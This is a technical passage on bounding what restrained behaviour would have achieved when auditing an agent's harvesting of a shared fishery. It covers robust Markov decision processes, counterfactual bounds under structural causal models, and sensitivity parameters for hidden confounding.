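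In the fishery, let the reward be 1 for each healthy period. A healthy stock is always worth more than a depleted one, so in both states the adversary minimizes the chance of a healthy stock next period, choosing a persistence of 0.7 and a recovery probability of 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.95, the equation gives a value of 10.8 for a healthy stock and 9.2 for a depleted one. Multiplying by 1 − δ converts these to discounted shares of healthy periods, 54% and 46%. As the discount factor approaches 1, both approach the long-run share, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3), or 50.0%. The highest long-run baseline is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83.3%, from a persistence of 0.9 and a recovery probability of 0.5.

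If the two errors are independent, restrained harvesting might have kept the stock healthy anywhere between 50.0% and 83.3% of the time. The agent managed 55%, so its shortfall is between −5.0 and 28.3 points, and the verdict is undetermined for any tolerance from zero up to 28.3 points. Errors of 0.07 in both probabilities are enough to bring the lowest baseline down to the agent's rate of 55%, so 0.07 is the breakdown value for errors of this kind.

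Only the lower limits on persistence and recovery matter for an accusation. If a biologist could establish that persistence is at least 0.75 and recovery at least 0.35, the lowest baseline would be 0.35/(0.35 + 0.25), or 58.3%, and the agent would fall below it. Either fact alone would leave the lowest baseline just under 55%.

### Independent and linked errors

The baseline falls to its lowest value, 50.0%, only if both errors are unfavorable to the stock at once. Whether that can happen depends on why the auditor's numbers might be wrong.

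The fishery's two intervals form an (s,a)-rectangular set, in which every state and action varies independently. An s-rectangular set still lets states vary independently, but it can jointly constrain the probabilities for different actions in the same state. Suppose a restrained crew chooses between the inner and outer fishing grounds with equal probability each period, and persistence is about 0.8 for both. If each figure could be 0.1 too high on its own, average persistence could be as low as 0.7. If the auditor limits the two errors to 0.1 in total, the average can't fall below 0.75. When the reference policy always takes the same action in a given state, only that action's interval affects the baseline, so the distinction doesn't matter.

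The set is non-rectangular if the uncertainty in one state depends on the uncertainty in another. Under Grand-Clément's test, the set is s-rectangular if it contains every hybrid of any two of its models, where a hybrid uses one model's probabilities in some states and the other's in the rest.

Many realistic sets fail the test, and Wang and Si give two common reasons. An analyst who estimates all the transition probabilities together gets a joint confidence region, in which a large error in one estimate limits the errors possible in the others. In other cases, a few hidden factors affect many transitions at once, as a patient's genetic background affects the course of a disease at every stage.

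Suppose that what the auditor doubts is how changeable the new climate is. In a more changeable climate, a healthy stock fails more often but a depleted one also recovers more often. The auditor can express this with a single number d between −0.1 and 0.1, making persistence 0.8 − d and recovery 0.4 + d. The baseline is then

h = (0.4 + d)/(0.6 + 2d),

which falls from 75.0% at d = −0.1 to 62.5% at d = 0.1. The agent's 55% is below the whole range. Its shortfall is at least 7.5 points, so the auditor accuses it unless the tolerance is that large. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Even at d = 0.1, restrained harvesting would produce 55% or less over 400 consecutive periods less than 1% of the time, allowing for the correlation between one period and the next.

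In the linked set, persistence still ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 and recovery from 0.3 to 0.5, as they did when the errors were independent. But the linked set excludes the model that combines the persistence of the most changeable climate, 0.7, with the recovery of the steadiest, 0.3. That model produced the baseline of 50.0%. If the linked set is right, that combination is impossible and the agent did defect, but an auditor who used the rectangular set would have excused it because of the 50.0% baseline.

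The auditor can also make this mistake by accident. The robust Bellman equation minimizes separately for each state, so it ignores links between states. Grand-Clément points out that its solution depends only on the smallest rectangular set containing the one the auditor supplied. If the auditor enters the linked fishery set, the equation will use d = 0.1 for the healthy state and d = −0.1 for the depleted one, and return 50.0% to 83.3% without any warning.

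A link between the errors doesn't always narrow the range. Suppose it is uncertain how well the fish grow in warmer water. Poor growth would lower both persistence and recovery, so they would be 0.8 + d and 0.4 + d. The baseline is then (0.4 + d)/0.6, which runs from 50.0% to 83.3%, the same range as for independent errors. The worst hybrid can now occur, because a single cause produces both errors. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the transition probabilities everywhere are fixed mixtures of a few distributions that vary independently, and the rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst case for a fixed policy is the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains the original set.

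The accusation therefore depends on whether the main doubt is about changeability or growth. The baseline calculation can't determine which, and an auditor who assumes the wrong link may accuse an agent that only adapted. A rectangular set reduces that risk because its range contains the range of every linked set inside it.

### What the auditor can compute

For a general linked set, finding the worst case is NP-hard even when the policy is fixed. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the problem of deciding whether a road map allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

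The puzzle can be turned into a robust Markov decision process in which the states are the n towns and the agent has no choices. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home town. The ambiguity set contains all transition probabilities that follow the roads and for which the probabilities of arriving in each town, summed over all the towns the agent might come from, equal 1. Under this last condition, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities that minimize the discounted total reward, which is lowest when every return takes exactly n steps. This happens only if the agent follows a round trip through all the towns. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is NP-hard.

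The arrival condition makes the problem difficult because it ties the roads out of each town to the roads out of all the others. Without it, the adversary could deal with each town separately, and the Bellman equation would give the answer.

This result is less discouraging if only a few numbers are uncertain. The linked fishery set has just one, d, so the auditor can try many values of d and solve an ordinary Markov chain for each. But six shared numbers with 20 values each already give 64 million models to solve, so this approach soon becomes impractical. Trying only the extreme values is enough in the fishery, because the baseline moves in one direction as d increases, but it is not safe in general. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the worst model is in the interior of the set.

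Rectangular sets have been used successfully for much longer. In 1973, Satia and Lave studied what researchers now call (s,a)-rectangular sets. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published robust Bellman equations and efficient algorithms for them. In 2013, Wiesemann and colleagues extended the theory to s-rectangular sets and proved that the general problem is NP-hard.

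Much of the work from 2026 gives faster algorithms for the rectangular case or establishes exactly how hard it is to solve. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* shows that an auditor can check in polynomial time whether a policy's worst-case value reaches a given threshold. The result holds for policies that always take the same action in a given state and for (s,a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, such as intervals and L1 balls. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves a stronger result for sets in which no probability may differ from its estimate by more than a fixed amount, as in the fishery. For a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic steps needed to find the best policy depends on the size of the model but not on how many digits its numbers have.

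*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to L1 balls. For balls based on ordinary straight-line (L2) distance, it shows that deciding whether the worst case reaches a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for the square-root problem since it arose in 1976. This difficulty affects only exact answers. An auditor who needs the baseline only to within a hundredth of a point can iterate the Bellman equation as before, and will have trouble only if the result falls almost exactly on the tolerance.

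An agreement may also set a condition instead of a quantity, such as requiring the stock to recover after every depletion. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the worst-case probability that a fixed policy meets such a condition. The paper assumes an (s,a)-rectangular set with linear constraints and leaves linked sets to future work.

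If the auditor has to derive the reference policy as well as evaluate it, s-rectangular sets are harder to handle, because the best policy may have to choose its actions at random. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives algorithms for sets that limit the total error across the actions in each state, as in the example of the two fishing grounds. The algorithms break each Bellman step into a few simple subproblems and are several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver.

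For linked sets, Wang and Si's review of recent work mentions one method that reliably finds the worst case but takes considerable computation. It also mentions others that are efficient only for particular families of sets, such as those that limit the total size of all the errors.

### Limiting the total error

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue that rectangular sets are too cautious because they include models in which every probability is wrong by the maximum amount at once. They compare a ball with the smallest box that contains it. In two dimensions the ball fills most of the box, but in many dimensions nearly all of the box's volume is in the corners outside the ball. When a model has many states, most of the models in its rectangular set therefore combine errors that are very unlikely to occur together.

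Their alternative is a single limit on the combined size of the errors across all states and actions. The resulting set of models is non-rectangular, but they point out that the usual proof of NP-hardness needs a set with many separate linear constraints, so it doesn't apply here. The problem may still be hard. They treat the set as a collection of rectangular sets, each of which divides the permitted error among the states and actions differently. The overall worst case is the worst case under the most damaging division. According to Wang and Si, this line of work has produced a polynomial-time method for L1 limits.

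The fishery is small enough to compare several sets directly. All four sets below are centred on the estimates 0.8 and 0.4 and allow an error of at most 0.1 in either.

| Permitted errors in persistence and recovery | Baseline | Verdict on 55% with zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Each up to 0.1, independently | 50.0% to 83.3% | undetermined |
| Squares add up to at most 0.01 | 54.8% to 80.5% | undetermined |
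| Sizes add up to at most 0.1 | 57.1% to 80.0% | accuse |
| Linked through changeability | 62.5% to 75.0% | accuse |

An auditor who reports only that "the probabilities may be off by 0.1" has not said how that error is measured, and the verdict here depends on the measure. The choice between the second and third rows is especially hard to justify, since few auditors could give a practical reason for adding up the squares of the errors instead of their sizes. The auditor would do better to treat a verdict as undetermined when it depends on a choice like that.

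The auditor also has to decide whether the errors stay the same over time. The linked range of 62.5% to 75.0% still holds if d varies from season to season independently of the stock, but not if d can depend on the stock, for example because other fleets fish harder whenever fish are plentiful. Persistence can then be low in healthy periods and recovery low in depleted ones, and the range goes back to 50.0% to 83.3%. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the transition probabilities can change in every period in response to the current state, the worst case over a linked set is the same as over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it.

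Limiting how often the transition probabilities may depart from their estimates can restore some of the lost precision. Grand-Clément describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", which allows at most k departures. If the auditor adds the number of departures so far to the state, the problem becomes rectangular again.

In the fishery, suppose that in a bad season the chance of a healthy stock in the next period is 0.1 lower than estimated, whatever the stock's current state. Part of the effect carries over into later periods, because a depleted stock tends to stay depleted for a while. Each bad season reduces the expected number of healthy periods by 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …), or about 0.17. If at most 100 of the 400 periods were bad seasons, restrained harvesting would have produced up to about 17 fewer healthy periods, and the lowest baseline would be 62.5%. The baseline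 would fall to the agent's 55% only if about 280 of the 400 periods were bad seasons.

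## Bounding what would have happened in one particular episode

The baselines so far describe the average outcome of restraint over many periods. But an accusation is often about one event, such as a stock's collapse in a particular season, and those who lost money will ask whether restraint would have prevented it. A similar question arises in medical malpractice law. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, note that establishing fault requires showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach in the standard of care. Even an auditor who knows every transition probability exactly may be unable to answer such a question.

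### One failed hatch

Suppose the agent fished on a spawning ground and the hatch failed. Hatches there fail 50% of the time when somebody fishes and 40% of the time when nobody does. The auditor knows both figures exactly and wants the probability that this hatch would have succeeded if the agent had stayed away, as the reference policy required.

The failure is itself evidence about the season, and an answer of 60% ignores it. Staying away would have saved the eggs if they were otherwise healthy and the boats stirred up silt over them, but it would have changed nothing if the water was so warm that the eggs would have died anyway.

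Every season belongs to one of four types, according to how the hatch would turn out with fishing and without it. The table shows three ways of dividing 100 seasons among the types. In all three, the hatch would succeed in 50 of the 100 seasons if there were fishing and in 60 if there were not.

| Relation between the two outcomes | Succeeds either way | Succeeds only without fishing | Succeeds only with fishing | Fails either way | Chance that staying away would have saved the failed hatch |
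|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing never helps | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0.6 |
| As opposed as possible | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 1 |

With fishing, the hatch fails in 50 of the 100 seasons. The last column gives the share of those 50 in which it would have succeeded without fishing. That share is at least 0.2, because the hatch succeeds in 60 seasons without fishing but only 50 with it, so at least 10 of the 60 must be among the 50 seasons in which it fails with fishing.

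More data can't show us which row is right, because in any one season the agent either fishes or stays away, so we never observe both outcomes for the same season. Even a randomised experiment would only confirm the 50 and the 60.

If the auditor assumes that staying away never does worse than fishing, only the first row is left and the chance is exactly 0.2. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the figure obtained under this kind of assumption is a valid lower bound even without the assumption. Making the assumption therefore rules out a chance higher than 0.2 but does not strengthen the case against the agent.

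Now suppose the auditor knows only that the chance of success without fishing is between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.5, staying away is no better than fishing on average, so it might have saved none of the failed hatches. Without the assumption, the lower bound falls to 0 and the upper bound is still 1. With the assumption, the bounds are 0 and 0.4.

A gap of 10 points between two actions would be clear in a record of 400 periods, but we can infer little from it about one season. The lower bound exceeds 0.5 only if staying away cuts the risk of failure by more than half, which here means a success rate above 75%. Staying away would then more likely than not have saved the hatch.

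### Structural causal models

A structural causal model makes such assumptions explicit. In a Markov decision process, it treats the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a noise variable U:

s′ = f(s, a, U).

U stands for everything else that affects the outcome, which in the example is the type of season. All the randomness is in U. To find out what a different action would have led to, the analyst calculates the probability of each value of U given what happened, changes the action, and applies f again with the same U.

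The transition probabilities determine how often each action leads to each next state, but not whether the values of U that are bad for one action are also bad for another. Many causal models therefore have the same transition probabilities but imply different outcomes for what would have happened in a particular episode. Statisticians call such a counterfactual non-identifiable.

Models that fit the same data can disagree widely about what would have happened to one individual. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes a hypothetical randomised trial in which patients' health depends on the dose of a drug. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, well below the average of 7.8 for that dose. The average at a dose of 6 is 9.7. Two models fit this trial perfectly. One assumes that patients keep their rank when the dose changes, which means Alice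 would have scored 6.9 at the higher dose. The other assumes that the ranks reverse, which means she would have scored 12.6.

This problem does not affect averages. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the counterfactual results over all the episodes a behaviour policy might produce gives the ordinary expected result of the target policy, whichever causal model is true. In the first row of the table, staying away succeeds in 20% of the seasons in which fishing fails and 100% of those in which it succeeds. In the last row, these figures are 100% and 20%. Both rows average to 60%, so an auditor judging a long record does not need to choose a causal model.

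For a single episode, the bounds can depend heavily on the details of the record. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, consider a court case in which an insurer wrongly refused to cover a woman's mammograms and she died of breast cancer. They use a model calibrated to real data to bound the probability that she would have survived with regular screening. In one version, nobody found the cancer before she died, and the probability is above 0.85 under every causal model. In the other, a late scan found an invasive cancer and she died despite treatment. In the model, a patient at that stage has only about a 1% chance of dying within six months, so her cancer was probably aggressive and earlier screening might not have stopped it, which brings the lower bound close to 0. A calculation that ignores her record gives a probability near 1 in both versions,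 because few women die of breast cancer in any five-year period.

### Picking one causal model

Most work on counterfactuals in Markov decision processes has dealt with non-identifiability by picking one causal model. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag proposed for this purpose. It gives each possible next state a score equal to the logarithm of the state's probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. This reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst draws random numbers consistent with what happened, then recomputes the scores using the same random numbers and the probabilities for the other action.

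Oberst and Sontag favoured this model because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. If one action led to outcome i, and an alternative would have multiplied the probability of i by at least as much as that of another outcome j, then the alternative would not have led to j. In their example, an action leads to four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second outcome occurs. Under the alternative action the probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Stability rules out a causal model that fits these figures but implies that the alternative would have produced the third outcome, even though the alternative makes the third outcome less likely and leaves the second as likely as before.

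With only two outcomes, stability implies that the action with the better average outcome never does worse than the other in any episode. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives 0.2 for the failed hatch.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, used Gumbel-max models to explain sequences of decisions, and *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses them to attribute responsibility among several agents. Oberst and Sontag left open whether any other model satisfied the stability condition. Haugh and Singal computed bounds over all the stable models for the patient whose cancer went undetected, and the two bounds were up to about 5 percentage points apart. There must therefore be more than one stable model, so stability is not a reason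 to prefer the Gumbel-max model to every other.

### Bounds over every causal model

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute bounds over all the causal models that fit the transition probabilities. They start from what Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim call canonical structural causal models, in which each value of U is a list of what the next state would be for every state and action. The four types of season are lists of this kind for a single state with two actions and two outcomes. A causal model then consists of a probability for each list. The analyst finds the bounds with a linear programme, choosing the probabilities that make the counterfactual as likely or as unlikely as possible while matching the known transition probabilities.

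A process with 10 states and 4 actions has 10⁴⁰ such lists, far too many to go through. Lally and colleagues prove that nobody has to. The bounds for one state and action depend only on its own transition probabilities and those of the state and action in the log, so they reduce to a short formula. Let q be the probability that the logged action had of leading to what actually happened, and p the probability that the other action leads to the outcome of interest. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome is

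at least max(0, (p − (1 − q))/q) and at most min(1, p/q).

For the failed hatch, p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, which gives 0.2 and 1 as before.

Lally and colleagues then narrow the bounds with two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, which they impose only for the outcome that actually occurred. Under the second, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, the outcome that occurred must be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it ordinarily is, and any outcome that could have occurred but didn't must be no more likely than it ordinarily is.

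With both assumptions, the range for the failed hatch is 0.2 to 0.6. Monotonicity sets the upper limit. Since success was possible but didn't occur, its probability without fishing can't exceed the usual 0.6. Stability has no effect here because Lally and colleagues apply it only to the failure. If they also applied it to the seasons in which fishing succeeds, as Oberst and Sontag's definition does, the probability would be exactly 0.2. So in this example, counterfactual monotonicity is a weaker assumption than supposing that staying away never does worse, despite its name.

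In a later paper, Lally and colleagues extended the formulas to cases where the analyst knows each transition probability only to within an interval. Where the two assumptions have no effect, the lower bound uses the lowest values of p and q, and the upper bound uses the highest p and the lowest q. If p is between 0.5 and 0.7 and q is 0.5, the bounds are 0 and 1, as found above for the hatch.

### From one step to a whole episode

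A different action at the first step of an episode can lead to states the agent never visited, so Lally and colleagues compute bounds for every state and action at every step of the log. These bounds form a counterfactual interval model, which is an interval Markov decision process whose intervals change from step to step. If the alternative policy reaches the same state as the agent did at the same step and takes the same action, the logged outcome is certain to recur. Everywhere else the intervals may be wide. Robust value iteration then gives a lower and an upper bound on what the policy would have achieved in that episode. It treats the intervals as independent, so it may combine probabilities from different causal models, which can make the bounds wider than necessary but not wrong.

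They tested the method on GridWorld, a small simulated grid where an agent tries to reach a goal without walking into a fire. They asked how well the optimal policy would have done in each of 100 episodes logged under a flawed policy. In the more predictable of two versions of the grid, the optimal policy's true expected reward is 333.

| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
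|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 trajectories | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 trajectories | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 trajectories | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| True model known | 249 | 387 | 138 |

All four ranges contain 333, as they should, because counterfactual results average out to the ordinary expected reward. A hundred times as much data narrows the range by 67 points, but unlimited data would narrow it by only 10 more. The remaining width of 138 points exists because many causal models fit the true transition probabilities. The true model gives the average of 333 exactly, so this remaining uncertainty is entirely about what would have happened in particular episodes.

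The intervals for the transition probabilities in this test hold with 90% confidence. Lally and colleagues prove that the counterfactual intervals have the same guarantee, but the proof assumes stability and monotonicity. The remaining 10% doesn't account for the chance that either assumption is false.

They also measured the risk of relying on a Gumbel-max model. They used 100,000 trajectories from each environment to derive two sets of policies, one using their bounds and the other assuming a Gumbel-max model. They scored both sets under the least favourable causal model that fits the true transition probabilities. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, the policies based on bounds averaged 34.6, almost the best possible score of 34.7, while the Gumbel-max policies averaged −4.80. In the more predictable GridWorld, the policies based on bounds scored 283 and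 the Gumbel-max policies scored 227.

This test favours the policies based on bounds, which Lally and colleagues designed to do well in the worst case. A Gumbel-max policy can do better if the true causal model is more favourable than the worst case. In the earlier paper, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average for a simulated sepsis patient whose treatment had ended in disaster, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened. But an auditor cannot find out which causal model is true, so another model that fits the data equally well could reverse a verdict based on the Gumbel-max model.

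### The fewest changes that would have helped

Lally and colleagues also use the interval model to look for a minimal robust intervention, a policy that changes as few of the logged actions as possible while still bringing the expected reward to a chosen level under every causal model and every set of transition probabilities in the intervals. To find it, they expand the state to include the number of changes still allowed, then run robust value iteration for each limit on the number of changes.

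In one GridWorld episode, the agent walked into the fire. With one change allowed, the method alters the second action so that the agent moves back towards the start. Most of the counterfactual paths then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. With two changes, it replaces the action that led into the fire, and more than 60% of the paths reach the goal. Analyses that assumed a Gumbel-max model often found that fewer changes would have been enough, but that finding doesn't hold under every causal model.

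This could show an auditor which decisions a bad outcome depended on, but it is a poor basis for blame. The method can select any action, including one that no cooperating agent would have taken. It also uses hindsight, because its intervals reflect how each step of the episode turned out. After a storm has destroyed the nets on the northern ground, they clearly should have been in the south, but the agent had no forecast. It is fairer to fix the alternative in advance as the reference policy and bound what it would have achieved, as the GridWorld evaluation did with the optimal policy.

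### Whether the assumptions can support blame

No experiment can test stability or monotonicity, because both concern how the outcomes of two actions are related in the same episode. De Lara calls the choice between such assumptions "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". He mentions that the statistician Philip Dawid dismissed counterfactuals of this kind as "metaphysical" in 2000 and recommended doing without them. But De Lara thinks ideas such as harm and fairness to individuals depend on these counterfactuals, so analysts should choose an assumption and state it openly.

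Some of these assumptions have good support from outside the data. Epidemiologists often assume that a risk factor never prevents the disease, which is the "never does worse" assumption in another setting. Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, generalise this assumption to more than two outcomes and leave the analyst to decide whether it is reasonable in a given field. For the hatch, a biologist might know whether fishing ever helps, perhaps by removing fish that eat the eggs. If fishing saves a hatch that would otherwise have failed in at most 5 seasons out of 100, the chance that staying away would have saved this hatch is between 0.2 and 0.3. For the chance to reach 0.5, fishing would have to save the hatch in 15 seasons out of 100.

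Monotonicity is harder to defend in general. Lally and colleagues argue that if an outcome was possible and didn't occur, we should treat it as relatively less likely under other actions too. This makes sense when the same luck affects every action in the same direction, as warm water does. But suppose a shoal is on either the inner or the outer fishing ground. Catching nothing on the inner ground is good evidence that the shoal was on the outer one, so success there becomes more likely than usual, which monotonicity rules out.

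Stability can also allow outcomes that an expert would rule out. Haugh and Singal describe a treatment that raises the chance of the best outcome from 0.5 to 0.6, lowers the chance of a middling one from 0.3 to 0.2, and leaves the chance of a bad one at 0.2. Even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, stability allows the possibility that an untreated patient who had a middling outcome would have had a bad one with treatment.

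How much this matters for blame depends on which end of the range an assumption moves. For the failed hatch, stability and monotonicity lower the upper bound and leave the lower bound at 0.2, so they can only help to clear the agent. In other cases they can create an accusation. In an example from Lally and colleagues, the logged action could have led to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it led to state 1. Suppose a cooperating agent would have been in a different state by then, one that leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. Without assumptions, the probability that it would have reached state 2 in this episode could be anything from 0 to 1. With both assumptions it is exactly 0.6, and the Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. If state 2 is a healthy stock and the auditor requires "more likely than not", the agent is blamed only because of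 assumptions that nobody can test.

It would therefore be safer to accuse an agent only on a lower bound that holds without the two assumptions, unless someone who knows the environment can defend them on other grounds. Dropping the assumptions often widens the bounds only a little. In the earlier paper's experiments, dropping both widened the average interval from 0.082 to 0.100 in the more predictable GridWorld and from 0.552 to 0.646 in the other. In particular cases, however, leaving out an assumption can make the bounds much wider. Haugh and Singal's bounds for the patient who died despite treatment were loose until they added an assumption.

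A better record of the episode may help more than any general assumption. Suppose half of all seasons are cool and half are warm. In cool seasons the hatch succeeds 90% of the time with fishing and always without it. In warm seasons it succeeds 10% of the time with fishing and 20% without. The overall rates are still 50% with fishing and 60% without it. But if the log shows that the season was cool, we know that staying away would have saved the hatch. If the season was warm, the chance that staying away would have saved it is between 0.11 and 0.22. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of how variables affect one another to rule out some causal models, which also tightens the bounds.

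A variable missing from the model can cause similar errors. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 sepsis patients and fitted a model to records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. According to their Gumbel-max model, about 10% of the patients died but would most likely have lived under a different treatment policy. That policy was in fact worse than the simulated doctors' policy. For one of these patients, it would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Computing bounds over all causal models would not have corrected the error, because those bounds start from the fitted transition probabilities. Lally and colleagues leave for future work the case in which unrecorded variables influence both actions and outcomes.

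## Sensitivity parameters for what the model leaves out

The range of baselines for the fishery depended on the auditor's assumption that each transition probability was off by at most 0.1. An auditor who can't defend a particular limit can instead calculate how large the error must be to overturn the verdict. The same approach works for faults that are harder to express as an error in a probability, such as a variable missing from the log.

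### Working back from the verdict

The breakdown value is the smallest value of a sensitivity parameter at which the conclusion no longer holds. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) traces the idea to Horowitz and Manski (1995).

For independent errors in the fishery, the breakdown value was 0.07 with a tolerance of zero. If r is the largest error the auditor allows in either transition probability, the lowest baseline is (0.4 − r)/0.6, which equals the agent's 55% at r = 0.07. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lowest baseline has to stay above 60%, so the breakdown value falls to 0.04. It falls to about 0.03 if the auditor also wants bad luck to explain the result less than 5% of the time.

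A verdict that clears an agent can be fragile too. An agent that kept the stock healthy 70% of the time would be above the baseline of 66.7%. But with an error of r, the baseline could be as high as (0.4 + r)/0.6, which reaches 70% at r = 0.02, so any larger error would leave the verdict undetermined.

A breakdown value applies only to the kind of error it measures. If the auditor is unsure only about how changeable the climate is, the largest possible error is 0.6, at which point recovery is certain. Even then the baseline is 55.6%, so no error of this kind can clear the agent. An auditor who reports a breakdown value of 0.07 should therefore also explain why the two errors might occur together.

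### Hidden variables in the log

Suppose the auditor took the recovery probability from logs of other fisheries, where crews held back mostly in cool water and nobody recorded the temperature. The auditor would find it hard to judge directly whether this could produce an error of 0.07, but may find it easier to judge how strongly the temperature could have influenced the crews' decisions.

Suppose crews held back in half of the depleted periods. To estimate what would have happened if they had always held back, the auditor can count each period of restraint twice, so that it also represents a period in which a crew fished freely. In general, a period's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the logged action. But if crews were more likely to hold back in cool water, the periods of restraint include too many cool ones, so the warm ones should have a weight above 2 and the cool ones a weight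 below 2.

Two models limit how wrong these weights can be. Rosenbaum's model, used earlier for the smoking data, compares two cases that look alike in the records and lets their odds of an action differ by at most a factor Γ. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, compares the true odds in each case with the odds estimated from the records. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, write it as

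1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u)/(1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

e(x) is the probability of the action given the recorded variables x, and e(x, u) is its probability given both x and the hidden variables u. If Λ (lambda) is 1, the hidden variables had no influence on the decision.

The same number means different things in the two models. With Λ = 2, the true odds can be twice the recorded odds in one case and half of them in another, so the true odds of two cases that look alike can differ by a factor of 4. An auditor who takes a plausible value of Γ from one study and uses it as Λ in another will allow for more hidden influence than intended.

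Suppose the logged probability of holding back is 0.5 and Λ is 2. The true odds are between 1/2 and 2, so the true probability is between 1/3 and 2/3 and the weight is between 1.5 and 3. Suppose also that the log has four periods of holding back, with recovery in two of them, so the outcomes are 1, 1, 0 and 0. With equal weights, the average is 0.5. Weighting the successes by 1.5 and the failures by 3 lowers it to 3/9, or 0.33, and doing the reverse raises it to 0.67.

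This range is wider than it needs to be. The periods of restraint are half of all periods and have to represent all of them, so their weights must average 2, but the weights that gave 0.33 average 2.25. If the successes have a weight of 1.5, the failures' weights must average 2.5, and the lowest estimate is 0.375. The highest is 0.625.

The narrower bounds are sharp, meaning no tighter bounds would be valid under the same assumptions. Jin and colleagues criticise an influential earlier method by Kallus and Zhou for a loose bound that leads to overly cautious policies. Dorn and Guo published sharp bounds for the marginal sensitivity model in 2023. These bounds depend on a cut-off at the fraction Λ/(Λ + 1), which is two-thirds when Λ is 2 (*Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, 2026). In that case, the highest estimate comes from giving the best third of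 outcomes the largest weight and the rest the smallest. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), Hess, Frauen and colleagues derive sharp bounds on the value of a whole policy, including policies that choose among more than two actions.

Sharper bounds can change how robust a verdict looks. If an agent's own recovery rate were 0.4, the simpler bound would fall to that rate at Λ = 1.5, but the sharp bound would not do so until Λ = 1.67. The sharp bound also never falls below 0.25, however large Λ becomes, because crews actually held back in half of the periods and the stock recovered in half of those.

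For the shared stock, the recovery probability of 0.4 came from periods of restraint. If crews held back half the time, the lowest recovery probability consistent with Λ is 0.2(1 + 1/Λ). If the persistence of 0.8 is correct, the baseline falls to 55% when recovery falls to 0.244, which requires Λ = 4.5. Few auditors would expect water temperature to have such a strong hidden influence.

The case against the agent is much weaker if the persistence probability came from the same kind of log. The lowest value of that probability is then 1 − 0.1(1 + Λ), for Λ up to 4, and the two probabilities together lower the baseline to 55% at Λ = 1.64. To explain the agent's shortfall, it would be enough for the crews' odds of holding back to have been 64% higher than recorded in good conditions and lower by the same factor in bad ones.

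### One hidden decision or many

The auditor may want to weight whole episodes instead of single periods. An episode's weight is the product of the weights of its decisions. If an episode has five decisions, each with a weight between 1.5 and 3, its weight can be anywhere from 7.6 to 243, and the largest possible weight is 32 times the smallest.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this ruins the estimate. In fishery terms, suppose half of all seasons are good and half are bad, and restraint makes no difference to either. Crews know which kind of season it is, but the log doesn't record it. They hold back with probability 2/3 in each period of a good season and 1/3 in each period of a bad one. Among seasons in which a crew held back five times in a row, good ones are therefore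 32 times as common as bad ones. Even with unlimited data, an analyst would conclude that constant restraint succeeds 97% of the time and constant fishing 3%, when the true rate for both is 50%.

A weaker influence widens the range of possible weights just as much, but over more decisions. With Λ = 1.1 and a logged probability of 0.5, the largest possible weight is more than 100 times the smallest after 50 decisions. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that when hidden variables can affect every decision, someone can almost always question the result.

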